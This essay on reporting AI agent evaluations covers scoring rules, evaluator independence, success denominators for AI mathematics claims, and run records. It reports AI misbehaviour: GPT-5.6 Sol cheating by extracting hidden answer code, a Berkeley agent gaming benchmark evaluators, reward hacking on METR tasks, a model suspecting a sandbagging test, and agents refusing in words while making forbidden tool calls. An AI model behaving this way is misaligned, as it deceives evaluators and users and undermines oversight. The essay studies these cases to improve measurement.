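Evaluators who audit their tests still have to decide how to score an agent that gets around them. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways.

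| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The first rule assumes that the model could not have done these tasks honestly. That may be too harsh, since a model can take a shortcut on a task it is able to solve. The last rule gives credit for work the model never did. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample. Here, discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a time horizon, which explains the very wide interval.

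METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A report with only the first row would have followed METR's usual method but misled readers about how much was known. The treatment of cheating changed Sol's estimate by a factor of more than 20, compared with a factor of two for GPT-5.4, where human review cut the estimate from about 13 hours to about 6.

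OpenAI recommends that reports state which apparent successes the reviewers disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. Reports should also give the number of runs in which the model refused the task, because an evaluator that records refusals as failures will understate what the model can do. *Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to detect. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the correct answers less reassuring.

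All these corrections depend on somebody noticing the problem. METR's cheating rate includes only detected cheating, so any that reviewers missed still counts as success. Long runs produce more text than people can read, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search the logs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper by CAISI (the AI testing centre at NIST), the UK AI Security Institute and others on how to build such a search tool and validate it in repeated rounds. The search tool is also a judging model, so readers need its version, prompt and error rates, just as they do for the model that marks the work.

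*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built to score well by exploiting evaluators alone. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100%, or almost exactly that, on six of eight well-known agent benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh, GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld. These results show that a high score alone can't rule out cheating, though they don't show that published scores on these benchmarks came from it. Buntz also cites earlier work by METR, which found reward hacking in every run on certain research tasks where the model could see the scoring function. The agent's access to the evaluator is therefore one of the most important facts to disclose.

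### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) lists what benchmark builders should check. It distinguishes *task validity*, which means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, from *outcome validity*, which means that a pass shows the agent did the task.

The checklist's requirements for outcome validity depend on the kind of evaluator. Builders who use test code should have people verify the tests and should measure how much of the relevant code the tests exercise. Those who use a model as the judge should provide evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. An evaluator that compares the final state of a database or file system should allow for every acceptable outcome. The checklist also asks builders to report known flaws and to publish the scores of trivial agents, such as one that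 does nothing. Such an agent needs almost no resources to run, and any score it gets directly measures false passes. TAU-bench, for example, gave credit for empty responses on some tasks.

An evaluator can meet the demand for human verification and still be poor. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet the later audit found 82 faulty tasks. A yes on a checklist records only that somebody checked. Readers learn more from how many items the reviewers examined, how many they rejected and how often they disagreed.

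### Independence

Even an accurate evaluator may work for somebody with a stake in the result. Readers should therefore know who chose the evaluator, who paid for the work, who controlled access to the system, and who could stop publication. An evaluator may be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI withheld other problems from OpenAI so that it could compare results on the two groups. Epoch reports that, on the hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 18% of those it could have seen. The unseen problems may have been easier, so the comparison can't rule out a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely. By disclosing the funding and withholding some problems, Epoch gave readers a reason to suspect an advantage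 and some evidence of its size.

METR depends on AI companies for access to the models it tests. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval requirement for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Disclosing these terms helps, but readers still can't see a report that a company has blocked.

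Anthropic agreed to different terms for a later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AP (2026) summarised one finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public has to take much of the reasoning behind such findings on trust, though it knows that material is missing. METR has also shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. It found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and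 wording (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its Claude models carry out, had less outside involvement. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had done. They rated 26% of the work at AL4, where Claude completes most of a task under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February 2026.

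The result depends on how strictly the rater applies the scale. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves at least 64% at AL3, just below the "leads" level. A slightly looser reading of AL4 could raise the 26% considerably. Part of the rise would still be real if the rating model applied the scale equally strictly in February and August, but some of it could come from the rater if Anthropic changed the model or its instructions in between. The most useful disclosures would be the rating prompt, the model versions for both dates, and a sample of records that people outside the company had rated without seeing Claude's answers.

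Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures such as the 26%, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed can't replace that check, because a company could double its pace with many different shares of AI-led work.

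Kirgis and colleagues had researchers grade an agent's attempts at the central questions of their own two unpublished papers, so the evaluators knew the subject as well as anyone but were far from neutral. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

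The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they could spot weak evidence that an ordinary reviewer might miss, and the agent couldn't find their answers online. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Both would bias them towards rejection. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews, along with the agent's files and logs for the paper that is now public.

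Two further facts make bias an unlikely explanation for the result. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and those reviewers raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. Both final papers also broke basic submission rules that don't depend on taste, such as the length limit. The experiment had only two papers and one set of original authors for each, so it is better evidence about these papers than about AI research in general.

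Kirgis and colleagues consider blind peer review a poor alternative, despite its greater neutrality. Papers take little effort to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Blind reviewers may also have only a few hours and know little about the exact question. Their comparison suggests that, at least on specialised work, more independent evaluators can be less expert, and that a programme may need more than one kind of evaluator to get both independence and expertise.

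### A weak evaluator in the open or a strong one in private

Suppose one laboratory publishes everything about the evaluator from the start of this section, which fails 5% of good work and passes 10% of bad work. A second laboratory uses a secret evaluator that fails only 1% of good work and passes only 1% of bad work. If an agent truly succeeds on 30% of tasks, the first laboratory will report a success rate of 35.5% and the second 30.4%. The second figure is closer to the true rate, but readers can correct only the first, because they can't tell whether the secret evaluator errs 1% of the time or 20%.

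FrontierMath suggests that even the owner of a closed evaluator may not know how many errors it contains. Epoch AI acted in good faith but greatly underestimated the errors in the benchmark. Outside mathematicians might have found them sooner if more of the problems had been public. For most claims, a weak but open evaluator is therefore more useful than a closed one, provided that the laboratory has measured the open evaluator's error rates.

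However, the correction assumes that the evaluator's error rates hold for the agent under test, and an agent that exploits the evaluator gets far more false passes than the agents on which the laboratory measured those rates. In the extreme case, which the Berkeley team came close to on six benchmarks, the evaluator passes all bad work. If it also passes all good work, the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible. Readers could then recover a result only if someone scored the stored runs again with a better evaluator.

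Making a test public can weaken it as an evaluator, because models may find it easier to pass without being more skilled. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

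A laboratory can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the tasks and answers private while publishing the method, the error rates and a few examples. Epoch AI does most of this for FrontierMath, publishing its prompt, its code and a dated list of corrections. Someone outside the laboratory still needs to check the material that stays private.

How much error a reader can accept depends on the claim. A buyer comparing two products can use a fairly weak evaluator if it errs equally often for both. A laboratory that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability has to show that its evaluator rarely marks a completed task as failed, because each of those errors makes the model look safer than it is.

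## Which runs are counted, and how much people helped

A programme that publishes only the work that passed evaluation can give readers a false impression, even if its evaluator is perfect. Readers also need to know how many problems the agent tried, which results the team left out and what people contributed. These questions became pressing in mathematics in 2026, when AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of open problems.

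In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao criticised how companies report solutions found by AI. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary in *FrontierMath Erdős*, he complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complained that outsiders can't tell how far human mathematicians guided the model, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

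### Ten successes out of how many

Suppose two laboratories each announce that an agent has solved ten open problems. The first laboratory's agent tried 12 problems and the second's tried 1,000, once each, so their success rates are 83% and 1%. If each attempt cost $200, the average cost per solution was $240 at the first laboratory and $20,000 at the second. Somebody with a similar problem would have good reason to try the first agent but little reason to try the second.

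The number of failures also affects how likely the ten successes are to be real. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred. With a couple of failures among 12 attempts, a false pass is very unlikely. With 1,000 attempts, an agent that solved nothing would get about ten passes.

The number of attempts can also differ from the number of problems. A thousand attempts could mean 1,000 problems tried once each or ten problems tried 100 times each. In the second case, the agent could solve all ten problems even if 99 of the 100 attempts at each one failed.

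The decision to stop can distort a result in a similar way. If an agent's true success rate on SWE-bench Verified is 60%, chance alone could lift the best of ten complete runs to about 63.4% on average. A team that keeps rerunning the benchmark until it likes the score will also tend to publish a figure that is too high. (Crashed runs that never enter the score can have the same effect.)

Readers need the total number of runs, including failures, to assess claims about the model. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true can ignore that number, because a correct proof settles the question however many attempts failed before it.

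In 2026, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried for one release but not for another. In February it took part in First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that OpenAI ran its model on all ten. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, presents "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

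A passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the cost of the tokens used to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, while Willison took the figure to be $2,000 per problem. Either figure covers only the ten selected problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős: separate counts for separate claims

Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős posed. For a new Epoch AI benchmark, he picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He considered them difficult, and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a proof checker checks whether it has succeeded.

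In the official run, five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different harnesses. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these in a separate table and keeps Astra's score at 3%. The benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), adds a category for solutions by anyone else, with or without AI.

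| | Official Astra run | All of Epoch's Astra attempts | Anyone, by 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 | 17 of 68 |
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | Varied, up to 6 | Unknown |
| Limits per attempt | $300 and 72 hours | Varied, often larger | Unknown |
| Cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 | Unknown |

The score of 2 can be used to compare models, because all five worked under the same limits. The count of 5 supports the claim that Astra can solve these particular problems at some price. The count of 17 matters to people who test later models, because the answers may have entered the training data. If Epoch AI had announced only that "Astra solved five famous open problems", the statement would have been true, but readers could not have worked out that each solved problem took at least $44,000 of computing.

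Adamczewski and Bloom also disclose a pricing mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated every cost and disallowed a third solution, a disproof of problem 1, because it had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra's budget tool still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, so Astra may have paced its spending differently than it would have with the right figure.

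The cost of the official run also needs qualifying. At $300 each, 68 attempts would cost about $20,000. But if 65 of them really cost $545 or more, Epoch AI must have spent about $37,000.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

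That is a better denominator than the August release had, but dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the share of open problems the model solves, because the two numbers are counts of different things. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI considered minor. Some families contain only partial progress, and some proofs may be wrong. The true rate could be higher or lower than the 9% the division gives.

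The compute figure also seems to leave out the failures. OpenAI says that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The real total could well be higher, because failed runs often continue until they reach a limit, as Astra's did on the Erdős problems.

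A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble, published recommendations for such cases. The group drew on more than 600 survey replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking laboratories not to test advanced problems on private models at all, and lists what those that do so anyway should publish.

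| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Not given |
| The prompts | Not released |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| The time and estimated cost for each result | One average for the whole collection |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried, with no list of failures |
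| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the prompts and compute times are missing. The 42% comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which also reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model could not solve. That list would be more useful than the total alone, because specialists could see whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones and whether the model had failed at whole areas of mathematics.

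The missing failures also matter for judging whether the results are correct. With more than 3,000 failed attempts, a check that wrongly passed one in a hundred would let through over 30 false results. Lean would catch nearly all of these among the formalised proofs, but more than half of the main results have not been formalised. Formalising can be a huge job. In May, OpenAI's model found an 18-page proof for another Erdős problem, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

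Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

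Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the model's checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. This is reasonable evidence for the results that people have studied closely, but it is hard to know how many those are. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and errors can go unnoticed for a long time in papers that experts can't read.

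A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A report on a formally checked result should therefore state which text the checker accepted and whether anyone compared it with the paper.

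### Four kinds of human help

"The AI solved it" can describe projects with very different kinds and amounts of human help. People can choose the question, supply knowledge that isn't public, steer the agent during a run or repair its output. A report should cover each kind of help separately, because a project may have a great deal of one and none of another.

**Choosing the question** is often a large part of mathematical research. Bloom chose the questions for the Erdős benchmark, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. It is unclear who chose the questions for the 722 manuscripts. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were very specific or went against expert opinion. These mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems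 itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people contributed less than readers might assume, but the 4,000 would also be a weaker denominator, because a model that sets its own problems can set ones it is likely to solve.

The wording of the question can also help the agent. The Erdős benchmark accepts either a proof or a disproof. Astra disproved problems 1 and 74, although Erdős had expected the opposite answer in both. A prompt that said "find a counterexample" would have revealed something that mathematicians had missed for decades. Without seeing OpenAI's prompts, nobody can tell whether they contained such hints.

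**Supplying unpublished knowledge** is the main issue in the dispute over Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Both sides have something at stake, since Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the complaint as coming from an academic who was working with a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. A log of every file and page the agent received would settle part of the dispute, but it would not show what the model had learned in training.

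Readers can also mistake a solution the agent found in published work for one it worked out itself. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, in The Decoder, explains that Bloom's site called a problem "open" if he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about. Epoch AI is clearer about what the agent could consult in its benchmark. The agent had no internet access and was given a fixed collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

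**Steering during a run** includes hints, corrections and decisions about which approach to pursue. For First Proof, OpenAI's models worked with feedback from experts, although the challenge's rules excluded human mathematical input. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight of the ten problems, while the public efforts solved three. Better unreleased models, expert help or larger budgets could explain the gap, and readers need details of all three to judge between them.

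OpenAI says nearly every one of the 722 manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Complete run records would be strong evidence even without access to the model, since they would include any message from a person.

**Repairing the output** ranges from correcting grammar to filling a gap in a proof. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts for OpenAI's August results. In the October release, people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability. AGMAI encourages laboratories to publish the model's first output alongside the edited paper, which would let readers see whether an editor had changed the mathematics.

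A single autonomy scale doesn't show these differences. In Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for example, "human supervision" at level AL4 could mean regular hints or one check at the end. Readers would learn more from a short statement on each kind of help and the hours people spent on it.

### How much a result varies

Astra scored 2 out of 68, or 2.9%. Epoch AI's chart shows an error bar of one standard error, about two percentage points, in each direction. With so few successes, an exact confidence interval measures the uncertainty better. The 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 10.2% for Astra, and from 0% to 5.3% for each model that solved nothing.

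The official run is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than, say, GPT-5.6 Sol. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, one model would get both about half the time. The repeated attempts tell us more about Astra itself:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
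| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every success on the other solved problems cost more, so a second official run would probably score 2 out of 68 again. This prediction is uncertain because the setups varied and because six successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. Epoch AI tried 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures between two and five times each, without success.

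The score can be this stable and still have a wide confidence interval, because the interval reflects uncertainty about how Astra would do on similar problems. Reports should state what kind of uncertainty an error bar covers. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, so a more precise estimate for new tasks requires more tasks.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 68 conjectures as independent draws from a larger collection. Bloom chose them according to his own taste, and seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight could solve all seven, though that would surprise them.

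Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems, which the scores alone don't show. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in its web app and six in Epoch AI's harness, but only four were the same, making eight in total. Some of the difference may come from the setup and some from chance.

### Registering a study in advance

Medical researchers register clinical trials by filing a dated plan before they begin. A research programme on agents could do the same, listing its tasks, number of runs, harness, budget, evaluator, rules for excluding runs and main comparison. If the team later dropped a third of the tasks or published only the best of ten runs, readers could compare the report with the plan and ask why.

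The Erdős benchmark comes close to this. Bloom selected the problems in advance, and every model had the same limits. But Epoch AI published the list together with the first results, so readers of those results have to trust that it fixed the list before the runs. For any model tested later, the public list works much like a registration.

Some may object that exploratory research can't be planned. A failed proof may lead to a better question, a bug may force a change of harness, and a new model may come out halfway through. Epoch AI's less systematic attempts produced three solutions that its official run did not count, and it would have missed them under a rule against unplanned work. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep plans private. OpenAI says it began using its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved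 at least one of them.

The objection is a good argument against compulsory plans for all research, but a registered plan can still allow changes. Epoch AI departed from its intended budget because of the pricing mistake, and the score is still usable because readers know what happened. Exploratory research can also report how many problems were tried, even without a plan. The software that starts the runs can add each problem to a list before the agent begins, with almost no extra work, and the team can publish the totals with its successes. OpenAI evidently kept some count of this kind, since it could report a figure of roughly 4,000.

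Neither method can stop a laboratory that is determined to cheat. The laboratory could edit its own list, or register five plans and report only the one that worked. An outside body that held dated copies of every plan and list would make both much harder.

Registration is most valuable when a team has a stake in one answer and many ways to reach it, as when a company compares its model with its rivals' or a team claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In the second case, the team benefits when the agent fails, so it could stop testing before the agent succeeds. Fixing the number of attempts and the budget in advance would prevent this. For an open-ended search for new theorems, a full count of the problems tried is enough.

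## Run records: what must be kept so that others can check a score

Salman and colleagues had two conflicting sets of scores for OpenClaw and NanoBot on the same 23 tasks. In the first set, taken from a 100-task benchmark, both systems averaged 0.457, with one point for a full success and half a point for a partial one. In the second, OpenClaw averaged 0.261 and NanoBot 0.348. OpenClaw's outcome differed on eight tasks and NanoBot's on ten. The researchers could not tell whether new runs, a different environment or a second round of scoring caused the differences, because nothing linked the benchmark's scores to the runs that produced them.

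With complete run records, they could have compared the two results for each task step by step. Without records, the only way to check a score is to run the agents again, which is often no longer possible. Companies withdraw old models, and a model that is still on sale may have changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that on the day DeepSeek released an update of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving the update under the old name. Services change too, as when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without a setting that many harnesses relied on. Those harnesses could not run the new models until someone edited the harness code.

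Repeating runs is also so expensive that Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their own evaluations only once. In *Rollout Cards* (a rollout is a run), Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) conclude that runs nobody kept are in practice lost. They add that researchers often think of a question only after someone has discarded the runs needed to answer it.

### What a final answer leaves out

A full record covers everything that passed between the model, the harness and the environment.

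| Part of the record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Versions, settings and dates | Whether two runs tested the same system |
| The exact input to every model call | Whether the harness shortened the task or dropped earlier steps |
| Every reply and tool call, with its time and the agent that made it | How the agent reached its answer, and whether it did anything forbidden |
| Everything the environment returned | Whether a tool failed, or the agent found a published solution |
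| The files the agent produced | Whether a better evaluator would reach a different verdict |
| Token counts by type | What the run cost |
| How the run ended | Whether the agent finished, gave up, reached a limit or crashed |
| The evaluator's output | Why the work passed or failed |

A log of final answers is enough to re-score a multiple-choice test, but not enough for most of these checks. Even a long log can omit the exact input. For example, lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, cuts off the beginning of a prompt that is too long for the model, issues a warning and logs the result as complete. A useful record includes the text the model received, which may differ from the text the tester meant to send.

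Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep less data. In the collection that Masters and colleagues released, a run takes up about 2 kilobytes for a multiple-choice question, 91 kilobytes for a TAU-bench task and 4 megabytes for a team of agents. The 1,056 team runs take up 4.3 gigabytes in total, which would fit on a phone. Privacy, security and the risk of leaking test answers are better reasons to withhold records.

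### Failed runs that vanish from the score

In April 2026, Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular software projects for testing and training models. They chose projects that calculate the kind of score a paper would cite, including SWE-bench, TAU-bench, OSWorld and MLE-bench. They checked what each project's code does when a run crashes, a time limit expires or a judging model gives an unreadable reply. None of the 50 showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

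They graded 11 entries as silently absorbing serious failures into the score, 31 as dropping failures without a visible count, and nine as logging failures but not showing them next to the score. These add up to 51 because simple-evals is counted twice, as two of its parts handle failures differently. The grades measure severity, so the descriptions don't always fit. FastChat, which calculates the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rankings, is among the 11 even though it drops failures instead of absorbing them into the score. If it can't read the judging model's score on MT-Bench, it records −1, then removes every −1 before taking the average.

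Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and crashes on 10. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 67% if they are left out of the total. Masters and colleagues traced what four of the projects would do if a container timed out during a SWE-bench test. SWE-bench's own code counts the timeout as a failure. Verifiers, a training library, may retry and record a success. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent can leave the task out of the results.

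The audit examined software rather than published papers, and a careful team can still count its crashed runs by hand. Masters and colleagues also chose which projects to audit, so their results don't show how common the problem is across all agent software. They have a reason to look for faults because they propose a format to fix them, but they link each finding to exact lines of code that anyone can check.

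### Two programs, two numbers

Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in reported results, of which 22 concern success rates, nine concern tokens or cost, and six concern timing. They describe these as cases where two codebases report different values for the same output, request, set of runs or test case, but most fit that description only loosely. By their own classification, only five come from re-scoring the same evidence. Thirteen compare separate runs or reports for the same model and workload, 12 involve the same name defined in two ways, and seven are contrasts within a single program. The largest gap, 24.6 points, comes from changing the wording of a prompt, which also changes what the model writes.

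One of the five is doubtful because it compares repairs GPT-4o made in SWE-agent with repairs it made in Agentless, and the two harnesses produced different work. The other four concern tokens or cost.

In one case, two ways of counting the tokens in a single request gave 260,421 and 130,213. Anthropic reports cached input separately from fresh input, whereas OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, includes cached tokens in the input total. A program that adds cached tokens to an OpenTelemetry total will count them twice. In another case, the cost estimator LiteLLM gave $0.091, while Anthropic's billing showed $0.054. When a task involves retries, SWE-agent counts every attempt and mini-SWE-agent counts only the last, so SWE-agent's figure can be 30% to 100% higher.

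Timing has similar problems. The run times of two scripts supplied with OSWorld differ by at least 30 seconds on the same task because of a fixed pause. The training programs TRL and verl can report step times that differ by up to a factor of five, because TRL times only the model update and verl times the full cycle. But a threefold difference between TRL and a third program, OpenRLHF, seems to be a real difference in speed.

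A report that gives token counts should state whether the total includes cached tokens and retries. If the run record keeps the provider's usage figures for each call, readers can recalculate the total either way.

### Scoring the same work twice

To isolate the effect of the reporting rule, Masters and colleagues scored published answers, code repairs, competition entries and agent runs, each set in at least two ways.

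| Benchmark | What they changed | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | The testing program or how it extracts the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA | The testing program or how it extracts the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing repair counts as a failure | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | The grader | 4.2 |
| TAU-bench | Whether the grader checks the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
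| MLE-bench | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

On SWE-bench, GPT-4o scored 15.6 points higher with the Agentless harness than with SWE-agent, but SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, compared with four for Agentless. If only submitted repairs count, the gap shrinks to 13.3 points. An agent that submits nothing has usually failed its user, so the larger gap seems fairer unless the testers' machines caused the missing submissions. A run record could show whether they did.

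On TAU-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One kind of grader checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state, and another checks whether the agent made the expected tool calls. An agent that makes the right booking by an unexpected route can pass the first check and fail the second. Masters and colleagues don't say which ranking is correct. A reader who saw scores from only one grader would not know that the ranking depended on the grader.

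The largest and least surprising effect comes from changing the definition of a pass. On MLE-bench, which uses past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, the same entries had a pass rate of 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. These figures mislead only if a paper reports a "pass rate" without defining it, and a definition needs only one sentence.

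Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as tasks become more complex. This is plausible, because a long run requires more decisions about what to count. But they tested only six benchmarks and did not change the same things on each, so the pattern in the table is weak evidence for their conclusion.

### New questions for old runs

Researchers can also use stored runs to check things the original scores did not measure. The GAP dataset has separate labels for the safety of an agent's written reply and the safety of its tool calls. Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 responses whose text was certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of these cases, the agent had visibly refused the request. For example, an agent might write that it can't share a customer's file while sending it. A safety score based only on the written reply would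 count all 1,002 as successes.

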